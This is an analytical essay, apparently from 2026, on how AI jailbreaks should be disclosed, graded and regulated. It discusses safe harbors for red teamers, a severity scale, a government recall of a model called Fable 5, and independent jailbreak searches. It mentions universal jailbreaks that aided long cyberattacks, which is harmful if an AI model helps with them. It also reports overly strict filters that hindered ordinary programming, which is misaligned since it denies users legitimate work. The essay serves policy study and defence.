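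Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose responsibly, or close their accounts. Promising not to sue should be easy, but protecting accounts is harder because an attacker can claim to be a researcher, and closing accounts is one of the main defences for a hosted model. They suggest that trusted outside bodies such as universities could vouch for testers. That would help a doctoral student more than a self-taught hobbyist, who may be just as good at finding jailbreaks.

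### Who should do the grading

Anthropic would grade Fable 5's jailbreaks on its own scale, which it drafted weeks after losing the model over a jailbreak. By Anthropic's test results, the technique in Amazon's report would give no capability gain and be graded CJS-0. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is helping to develop it. With the scale, people can at least check how serious a jailbreak is by running the same task on other models. But companies like to say that their models withstood testing, so they have a reason to grade jailbreaks low.

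The Forum is only a partial answer. In the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director describes it as an industry-supported non-profit with six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is harder for one company to bend a standard that its rivals have also agreed on, but all six would still benefit from a scale that made jailbreaks look minor.

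Governments don't share that interest, but the June order showed what can go wrong when officials decide without a published test. One person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Companies now know that the government can remove a model, but not what kind of jailbreak would make it do so. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early August the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Such tests can show how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but officials would still need a way to judge how serious a particular hole in those safeguards is.

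Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has the right skills, and it tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the Center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The Center could measure the capability gain from a reported jailbreak within days and publish its severity level, and elected officials could decide what level justifies a recall. This would make a necessary recall easier to defend.

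A grading body would also have to consider the harm done by strict safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk from the technique, even though the technique was easy. After the model returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Under both scales, a jailbreak that gains an attacker nothing scores zero, yet Anthropic responded to this one with a filter that made ordinary programming harder. If Anthropic had followed its own scale in June, it might reasonably have left the filter alone.

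### Whether low severity could count as solved

Judging jailbreaks by severity is a lower standard than requiring that none exist, but ordinary software isn't free of flaws either. It makes more sense to focus on the flaws that let someone do serious damage.

Considering severity also makes the cost standard easier to apply. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find hardly matters if it yields only harmless information, such as a recipe for pancake batter. The capability-gain score estimates what the attacker gains from the effort.

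A severity score describes one jailbreak that somebody has found, but whether the problem is solved depends mostly on the jailbreaks nobody has reported. Every known jailbreak of a model could rate CJS-0 even though a more patient attacker could find a critical one. A company could also keep its published scores low by making jailbreaks hard to report, and scores can fall because rivals have released models with weaker safeguards.

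A developer would therefore need to report both how severe the known jailbreaks were and how thoroughly people had searched for them. It might claim that independent testers who were free to publish had spent a year and several million dollars on a model and found nothing above CJS-1, with severity measured against the tools available when the search began. That would be a demanding and useful definition of "solved". GPT-5.6 would almost certainly have failed to meet it in July 2026, because AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks that helped with long cyberattacks. Fable 5 might have passed, but Anthropic's own staff did some of the thousands of hours of testing before its release, and nobody has published a search that meets all these conditions.
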